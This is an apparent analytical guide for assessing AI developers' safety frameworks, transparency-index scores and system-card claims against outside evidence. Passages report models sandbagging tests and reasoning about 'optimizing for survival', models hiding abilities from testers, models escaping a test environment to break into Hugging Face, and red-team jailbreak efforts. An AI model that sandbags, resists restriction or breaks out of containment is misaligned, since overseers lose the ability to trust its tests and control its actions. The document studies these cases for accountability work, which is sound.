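Suppose a company makes 20 material changes to its framework. Its blog post clearly describes eight, mentions the general subject of five, and leaves out seven. The strict rate counts the five partial mentions as unannounced, which gives (7 + 5) / 20, or 60%, while the lenient rate counts only the seven omissions, which gives 7 / 20, or 35%. With so few changes, the 95% confidence interval for the strict rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so one revision is weak evidence of a company's habits. The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the text. Counting one of the omitted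 changes as three would raise the strict rate to 14 / 22, or 64%.

### What Zhu found

Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight pairs for which the company had published an account of the changes. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts them as announced, was 30%, so about a third of the changes were partly announced. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of the changes in any of them.

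| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
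| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% becomes 70%. The data support the claim that companies usually loosen a promise when they revise it, but not that frameworks as a whole got weaker by any particular amount.

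Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely, but they more often described weakenings in vague terms. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added.

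### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the sole author, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the checks, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed almost perfectly with the final codes on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". The gap between 70% and 52% depends on that distinction, so it is the least secure of the main results. Anthropic's models also coded Anthropic's own framework, which is another reason to want human coders.

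The lenient rate changed a great deal during the work. It was 53% in an earlier round of coding, before Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The published interval of 59% to 69% accounts for chance variation between changes but not for disagreement between coders.

Eight pairs are also too few for most comparisons. The strict rate was 61% for revisions with an itemized changelog and 70% for those described in prose, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. That is too little evidence to conclude that the law made things worse, but there is no sign of improvement either.

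An assessor can still safely use the study as evidence of individual changes, because Zhu published the old text, the new text and the company's account for each one. For example, the claim "OpenAI weakened its commitment to external access in 2025 and did not mention this in its changelog" does not depend on a rate.

### A reason for a change is not a list of changes

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a reader who wants to hold the company to its promises needs to know what changed, and a justification explains why. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer by requiring a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy that with a general description too.

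Anthropic writes in the changelog of its Frontier Compliance Framework that it revised its risk tiers in March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That explanation may well satisfy the law, but it doesn't show whether any tier became easier or harder to reach, and readers can't check because the earlier version has been withdrawn.

Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, would meet this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu examined the redlined revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries published with it did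 not identify two of them.

A legal duty to list the important changes to a document, and to say whether each one strengthens or weakens it, would fill gaps that a redline leaves. Anyone who saved the old version can produce a redline in seconds, but it doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones or show where a deleted promise went. Nothing that Anthropic published states the direction of two of the five changes, so readers have to work it out for themselves. Companies also didn't identify six of the eight commitments that they moved elsewhere, including Anthropic's plans for security audits, a version of which survives in its compliance framework. The list would also fall under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, so a company that listed a weakening as a "clarification" would be taking a legal risk that it doesn't take with a vague blog post.

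Such a duty would still depend on the company's view of what is material. SB 53 doesn't define the term and applies it to the framework as a whole, so a company might decide that ten small changes that each weaken the framework don't add up to a material modification. However, the list would be easier to check than to write. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the right format. In one entry, Anthropic corrects its description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". It prints both wordings, so a reader can see at once that the second covers fewer models.

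## Using scores from independent indices

Coding many companies' documents against a fixed list of questions takes months, but others have already done much of this work for the best-known developers. An index collects the answers from disclosures scattered across websites, system cards and policies, so an assessor can cite an answer without reading every document behind it. SaferAI's framework scores and the AI Accountability Lab's grades each cover one kind of document. Two broader indices cover a company's practices as a whole.

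*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of how responsibly they develop AI. The overall grades ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

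No newer edition of either index had appeared by early December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's home page still featured the July edition of the Safety Index on 2 December, but the index comes out twice a year, so a new edition could appear within weeks. The Transparency Index is a year old and covers models that were current in May 2025, so it is best used as a baseline from before the transparency laws took effect. For example, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned a point for disclosing the size of its training data, but both have since published a size band in their EU summaries. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the EU template and expect the summaries to raise scores in the next edition.

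### How each index produces a score

The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects, each worth one point. The team asked companies to submit a report answering every indicator, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, the team collected public information. Two team members scored each answer independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

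For the Safety Index, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into grading sheets. The reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

| | Transparency Index | Safety Index |
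|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Disclosure | Safety practices, judged largely from disclosures |
| Can companies submit information? | Yes; seven of 13 wrote their own reports | Yes; five of nine answered a survey |
| Do raters agree? | On 89.4% of answers | Unknown, because individual grades are confidential |
| Weights | One point per indicator | Each reviewer decides within a domain; the six domains count equally |
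| Who runs it | Academic researchers, mostly at Stanford | A nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI |

The 89.4% agreement rate needs to be corrected for chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31, so two people who awarded points at random at that rate would have agreed 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The actual raters' agreement was about 75% of the way from that level to perfect agreement, or (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), which is good for judgments of this kind. Nobody outside the institute can do the same calculation for the Safety Index, because a domain grade of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D.

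The Safety Index is meant to assess companies' conduct, but it mostly has to rely on what they disclose. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The current harms domain is a partial exception because it includes reported incidents and models' results on four outside sets of safety benchmarks. In the other domains, an F may mean only that a company has published nothing.

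Companies that cooperate with an index tend to score higher in it. In the Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. Some of this gap reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that depend on plainly public material, such as the terms of use, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. That gap is much smaller, so companies probably gained many of the extra points by writing reports, which let them publish facts that the team could not have found.

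Each organizer also has interests that an assessor should mention. The Stanford center behind the Transparency Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM ranked first in the index. One of the researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that the partnerships did not affect the results. In the Safety Index, one of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could disclose a great deal about its models and still do badly on both.

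### DeepSeek in both indices

Among the eight companies that appear in both the Transparency Index and the Safety Index, Anthropic ranks first in each. Its overall ranks differ (fourth in the Transparency Index, first in the Safety Index) only because the Safety Index does not include IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three companies ahead of it in the Transparency Index.

DeepSeek's rank changes the most between the two indices. Of the eight companies that both cover, it ranks fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. It scored 32 in the Transparency Index, only three points below OpenAI. In the Safety Index, where 4.0 is an A, DeepSeek scored 0.47 and OpenAI 2.28. The Transparency Index's results by topic explain most of the gap.

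| Share of indicators met in the Transparency Index | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 0% |
| Computing power | 44% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 20% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 71% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek earned many of its points by explaining how it built its model, which it also released for anyone to download. The Safety Index gives little or no credit for that. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblowing policies and safety frameworks, and DeepSeek has published no framework. DeepSeek received an F in four of the six domains and a D- in the other two. The two indices therefore give consistent results for DeepSeek on the topics they share, and its totals differ mainly because the indices cover different topics.

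Timing may also matter a little, because the Transparency Index scored DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, while the Safety Index used evidence from up to 17 months later. DeepSeek also commented on its draft scores for the Transparency Index but did not answer the Safety Index's survey.

An assessor can partly correct for an index's design by adding up only the relevant indicators. The Transparency Index gives a company the same credit for reporting its water use as for reporting its risk tests. Ten of its 100 indicators cover the model's risks and built-in safeguards. If only those ten are counted, IBM still comes first with nine points, but OpenAI rises from seventh place to joint second with Anthropic, at seven points each, and Writer falls from second to sixth. This ranking is more relevant than the published one to an assessment of catastrophic risk, although it uses only ten indicators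 and still measures only disclosure.

### The fall from 58 to 40

The best-known result of the Transparency Index is that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The exact figure, 40.69, appears as 40 in some places and 41 in others.) The two averages cover different companies and different indicators, so they do not show that AI companies became about a third less transparent in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* announced the result under that headline but also noted that the criteria had changed.

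The average for the nine companies that appear in both editions fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the decline came from changes in which companies were included. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

The way the team obtained the information also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to prepare those for Anthropic and Mistral. Leaving out these two leaves seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years.

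| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition, mean | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Nine companies in both editions, mean | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The same nine, median | 55 | 41 | −14 |
| Seven that wrote their own reports both times, mean | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| The same seven, median | 56 | 41 | −15 |

The means and medians differ so much because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven companies lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but Amazon lost only two points. A claim about "the average company" therefore depends heavily on IBM's score. It is more accurate to write that seven of the nine companies scored lower than the year before.

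Even that does not prove that seven companies disclosed less, because the indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024. Another 55 are new, and the team rewrote, split or merged older ones to make the remaining 36. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their top five data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information. Overall, the changes probably lowered scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

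An assessor can isolate a real decline only by comparing the same company's answers to the same question over time. Wan and colleagues did this and found several clear cases. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, then didn't disclose the size of the training set for its next model. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but later gave only the type and the total hours of computing. In each case, the public lost information about a flagship model, and changes in scoring can't explain the loss.

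These examples show that some companies stopped disclosing some information, but not how common this was. Wan and colleagues do not give a combined score for the nine unchanged indicators. An assessor could calculate one from the published answers, since nine companies and nine indicators make only 81 pairs per year. The comparison would still be between different models in each year, which matters for Mistral because its flagship had downloadable weights in 2024 but not in 2025.

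Response rates are a cleaner sign of declining cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted submitted a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The team contacted more companies in 2025 (23, up from 19), but the number of reports still halved, from 14 to seven. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

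The Safety Index changes less between editions, with 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous one, but its letter grades can exaggerate small movements. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C now, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just crossing the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more substantial, with lower grades in four of the six domains, but part of its drop in information sharing, from C to D, may come from not answering the survey, which it had always answered before.

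### When to cite the total, an indicator or the document

Total scores can support a broad statement about many companies or a claim about a large gap between two. An assessor could write that 13 major developers met an average of 41 out of 100 transparency indicators in 2025, or that IBM disclosed far more than xAI. A gap of a few points doesn't show that one company was more transparent than another. Anthropic's 46 is five points above Google's 41, but Google wrote its own report and Anthropic did not, and responses to the draft scores alone changed totals by almost 10 points on average. Even copying a total takes some care, because one passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, while the published average is correct only with 46 and 31.

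For most findings, a single indicator is more useful than an overall score. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and reported the results on release. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so every company's benchmark scores may be inflated by an unknown amount. Readers can check specific findings like these because Stanford CRFM publishes the evidence for each score.

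A score of zero means that the team found no sufficient disclosure. Google has a zero for naming the outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks, but this is not evidence that it uses none. The written explanation can be more informative than the score. For 27 indicators, Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary, so an assessor can report that it refused to disclose the information, not just that the information is missing. Google was more specific, and argued that exact figures for computing power, together with other technical details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models.

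Reviewers for the Safety Index grade whole domains rather than single indicators. An assessor can cite a domain grade, with its date, as the panel's opinion, but the grading sheets and survey answers in the appendices are better sources for facts. The survey answers are the most valuable part because they contain statements that companies may not have made elsewhere. Three questions cover the internal use of models, on which SB 53 requires only confidential reports. The 2026 survey also covers each outside evaluator's financial and other ties to the company, which would help an assessor judge how independent a test in a system card was. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but their answers are still the companies' own claims.

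Claims about what a model can do, or how dangerous it is, need the underlying document.

| Claim | What to cite |
|---|---|
| Major developers disclosed little in 2025 | The Transparency Index's average, with the number of companies |
| Few developers reported risk tests when they released a model | The single indicator: four of 13 |
| Experts judged Mistral's safety practices to be poor | The Safety Index's grade, with its date and the survey Mistral did not answer |
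| OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology | The system card alone |

The same applies to anything a company has published since an index's cut-off date. The Transparency Index scored OpenAI on o3, so a point it gave for o3 can't support a claim about GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Automated scoring and the AI Transparency Atlas

Wan and colleagues took a year to produce their index, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3. For each topic on a list, such as jailbreaks or training data, its software searches the web and passes the results to three language models. Each of the three labels the topic as documented in detail, merely mentioned or absent. The software takes the majority label for each topic and combines these into a percentage, with 45% of the weight on critical risks and safety evaluations.

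At that price, an assessor could score every new model on its release day and again each month. But the results are hard to trust. Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI scores about 80%, among the best of all providers, whereas it ties for last place in the Transparency Index with 14 points out of 100.

The weights cannot explain this gap. xAI scored zero on all ten of the Transparency Index's indicators for risks and built-in safeguards, so extra weight on safety should have lowered its score. New documents may explain part of the gap. The Transparency Index scored Grok 3, and in November 2025 xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 that covers refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks. The standards also differ, since the Transparency Index gives a point only if a disclosure meets all of an indicator's criteria. The rest of the gap could be error, but Mamirov and colleagues report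 no comparison with human scores, so nobody can tell how much error there is.

The majority vote offers less protection than it seems to, because all three models read the same search results. If the search misses a system card, all three will probably label its contents absent. The majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) if each model were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, but with shared search results the vote will be wrong as often as the search fails. Language models may also share a tendency to overrate text that sounds specific. The searches cover blog posts and other public pages, and Mamirov and colleagues mention no rule that limits them to a company's own sites, so an outsider's description could earn a company credit. The work would be difficult to repeat exactly, because the text describes 23 subsections and the table of weights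 lists 36.

Wan and colleagues tested automation more carefully by building an AI agent on Claude 4 and comparing it with their own searches for the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the team on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It did best on usage and policies, where facts are scattered over many pages, and worst on data and computing power, which require close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so the team reviewed everything it found, and no AI system determined a published score. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still can't label documents that the search missed.

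An assessor can therefore let software collect the passages and have a person decide whether each one answers the question. If there are too many for a person to read, the assessor can check a random sample by hand to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. When a check of 50 answers finds no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 6% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). For 50 models and 36 topics, that could still mean about 100 wrong answers out of 1,800. The assessor should sample the answers labelled "absent" separately, because checking them means searching for the document again.

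## Checking developers' statements against independent evidence

Companies supply much of the evidence behind their own index scores, so a good score doesn't show that a company's statements are true. An assessor can compare a company's documents with each other in an afternoon. Comparing its test results with outsiders' results takes longer, because the test conditions usually differ. Lawsuits, regulators' inquiries and incidents can reveal more than either comparison, but this evidence emerges slowly and covers only a few companies.

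### A company's documents against each other

Two documents from the same company are not independent evidence, because the company controls the content of both. But if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and an outsider can establish that without access to the model.

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute of this kind within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The dispute was over whether OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards before its own staff used the model widely. Such safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

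OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of the capability threshold, risk and required safeguards for each level. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, could get around the company's own monitoring.

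OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had done so at a launch. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that this activates "the associated safeguards". Much later, it concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which checks the model's work only afterwards, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It calls the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and says it meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it had no robust test for it and relied on proxies.

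The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its internal experts had confirmed the proxy results. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

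The critics' reading fits the text better, since the column that lists the safeguards doesn't include the condition. An outside reader had also understood it this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but adds "probably". That word slightly supports OpenAI's claim that the text is ambiguous. So does the framework's logic, because the risk that the safeguards address depends on autonomy.

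OpenAI's factual claim about autonomy is harder to judge. In the same card, OpenAI says the model has "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that CAISI, the US government's testing center, saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. These remarks don't prove that the model met the framework's definition, but they make OpenAI's denial, which is based on proxies, less convincing.

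It is also unclear whether SB 53 made this framework binding. Nolan treats it as binding in a February article but calls it voluntary in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). OpenAI did not publish its separate framework for SB 53 until May. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official ruling on the dispute was publicly known by early December. An assessor can safely report that OpenAI released the model without monitoring it considered adequate for a safeguards report, and that OpenAI denies having needed one, but not that OpenAI broke the law.

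The May framework led to another accusation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier in each category, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the May framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

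That reply is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, where the Preparedness rating gives readers similar information, but it is weak for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate. If OpenAI never assigned a tier, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it did assign one, SB 53 seems to require at least a summary of the result in the transparency report. An assessor could ask OpenAI whether it assigned a tier.

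### Deep Think and xAI's honesty threshold

Google's two answers about Gemini 3's updated Deep Think mode, described earlier, are harder to test. Both can be true, and in the second Google says it ran additional evaluations, which it has not published. An assessor can record that Google says it ran them, but cannot report the results.

xAI's case needs only a comparison of two numbers. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. The objection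 is sound, and a threshold is worth little if the company can decide after the test which models it covers.

xAI's next example, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the threshold, so it must be the rate of lying. An assessor should take such a figure from the model card. It also leaves almost no margin. If the test had 1,000 questions (an invented number), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 52%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit.

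### Stated results against outside tests

The GPT-5.3-Codex card also contains results from outside testers, including Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. The table compares these results with OpenAI's own results on its Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated network attacks.

| Test | Success means | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Cyber Range | At least one success in 16 attempts | 47% | 53% | 80% |
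| Irregular: network attacks | Average over repeated runs | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | Average over repeated runs | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading defenses | Average over repeated runs | 53% | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI and Irregular both found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at network attacks than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI measured a gain of 27 points and Irregular measured 18. They used different tasks and ways of counting, so their agreement is decent evidence that the improvement was real. Their results also agree that the model is weak at evasion. Irregular found no real progress in evading defenses, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the Cyber Range scenario in which it had to avoid detection.

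OpenAI's and Irregular's results disagree about GPT-5.2 Thinking, which has the lowest score of the three models on OpenAI's range and the highest on Irregular's network attacks. Missing results partly explain this. OpenAI's list of scenarios shows no result for GPT-5.2 Thinking on four of the 15, but the model's 47% score counts all four as failures. On the other 11 scenarios, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven (64%) and GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten (91%), which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding software but used its own software for at least one of the older models. It used only a subset of its challenges, so a score of 100% may be based on only a few.

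The rule for counting success matters even more when someone quotes the 80% alone. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of passing a scenario on OpenAI's range, while averaging over runs would give it a score of 20%. OpenAI's rule is suited to testing whether a model can do something at all, while Irregular's is better for estimating how reliably the model does it.

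In another test, CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which require a model to respect realistic constraints and recover from unexpected events. Counting rules can't explain this result. OpenAI acknowledges that its own range has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network. The most likely explanation is that Irregular's scenarios were harder, which makes "80% of attacks succeed" a poor description of what the model could do in the real world.

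### How much work is a jailbreak?

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both tried to get past the safeguards on cyber requests, and the institute needed far less time. OpenAI's red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks (prompts that worked on all six forbidden test requests), or about one every 229 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that bypassing its monitor requires a lot of effort. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

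Skill is one reason for the difference. OpenAI noticed that its better red-teamers succeeded faster, while weaker groups spent more time and found nothing, so the average is a poor measure of what a capable attacker could do. The definitions also differ. The institute's jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the requests in a dataset supplied by OpenAI, but this allowed up to 200 tries at each. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of only 0.75% per try would produce that result. Someone who needed that many tries might also lose their account, since OpenAI tracks repeated suspicious requests.

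An assessor could therefore cite both results, but for different claims. The institute's result shows that experts could break the safeguards in little more than a day's work, but not that an ordinary user could or that OpenAI would fail to notice.

All these outside results reached the public through OpenAI's card, so OpenAI decided which ones to include. Including unflattering ones makes its selection more credible, but a report published by the tester, such as SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra, is better evidence.

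Sometimes a company's published score differs from the one it used for its decision. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or only partly answered 8.3% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 Thinking 30%. OpenAI says that refusals lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's published score, but that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. This rule is cautious, but it means that an outsider who compares the published score with a threshold may reach a different conclusion from OpenAI's.

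### Models that recognize tests

A second tester usually makes a result more reliable because two testers seldom make the same mistake. That advantage shrinks if the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use, because that can mislead both testers.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card contains some evidence of this. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, and a model is easier to catch when it writes down such a plan.

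An outsider's test can add much less evidence than it seems to if the same models fool both the outsider and the developer. In the earlier example, where tests wrongly clear 5% of dangerous models, one pass lowers the chance of danger from 50% to 5%, and a second, independent pass lowers it to 0.3%. Now suppose that 3% of dangerous models, included in that 5%, pass both tests because they recognize tests and hide their abilities. The second pass then lowers the chance only to about 3.3%.

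A model can't get a high score on a test of ability by pretending, because it has to solve the tasks. If a developer reports that a model is weak at something and a sound outside test finds that it is strong, assessors should normally accept the outside result. Good results on tests of conduct are less reliable, because a model that refuses harmful requests only when it suspects a test will look safe to everyone who tests it.

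### Lawsuits and regulators' inquiries

Lawsuits sometimes involve alleged data sources that a training-data summary leaves out. Besides noting the missing lists of crawled domains, the AI Accountability Lab found in August that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, but Anthropic's summary does not mention Reddit.

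This silence makes the suit useful, because the suit gives an assessor who wants to know whether Claude was trained on Reddit content a specific claim to follow. But the silence doesn't confirm the allegation, and the complaint is only one side's account. The company's formal answer, evidence given under oath and a court's findings of fact would all be better sources, but they may not appear for years. A settlement may leave the question permanently unanswered.

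Regulators' actions also need careful interpretation. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena shows that officials want information, but it is not evidence that they have found a violation.

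In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. The announcement, the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. If the case goes ahead, the court could compare statements in OpenAI's published documents with its internal records, which no outside reader can do. Until then, the claims are a public authority's allegations. Before linking the suit to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an assessor should check whether the complaint covers that model and whether it relies on SB 53.

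More such cases may follow. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the attorney general's office is adding in-house expertise on AI. Assessors will probably find more evidence about companies based in California than about others, so they can't treat the number of inquiries as a measure of misconduct.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had left an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned of this from OpenAI's announcement, not from any document that SB 53, California's AI safety law, required. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. The state said that the incident didn't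 meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

An assessor relying only on the required documents would therefore have missed it. California will publish a yearly summary of incident reports from 2027, but the state will have no reason to include an incident that nobody had to report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that companies had known of events they hadn't made public. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

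The incident also provided a check on OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.6, which it had rated High, one level below Critical. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating but promised a technical report after a review.

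The experts may have been right, but the incident doesn't prove that the published rating was wrong, because two models took part and the unreleased one may have done the hardest work. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, but he also pointed out that the definition of Critical is open to dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels".

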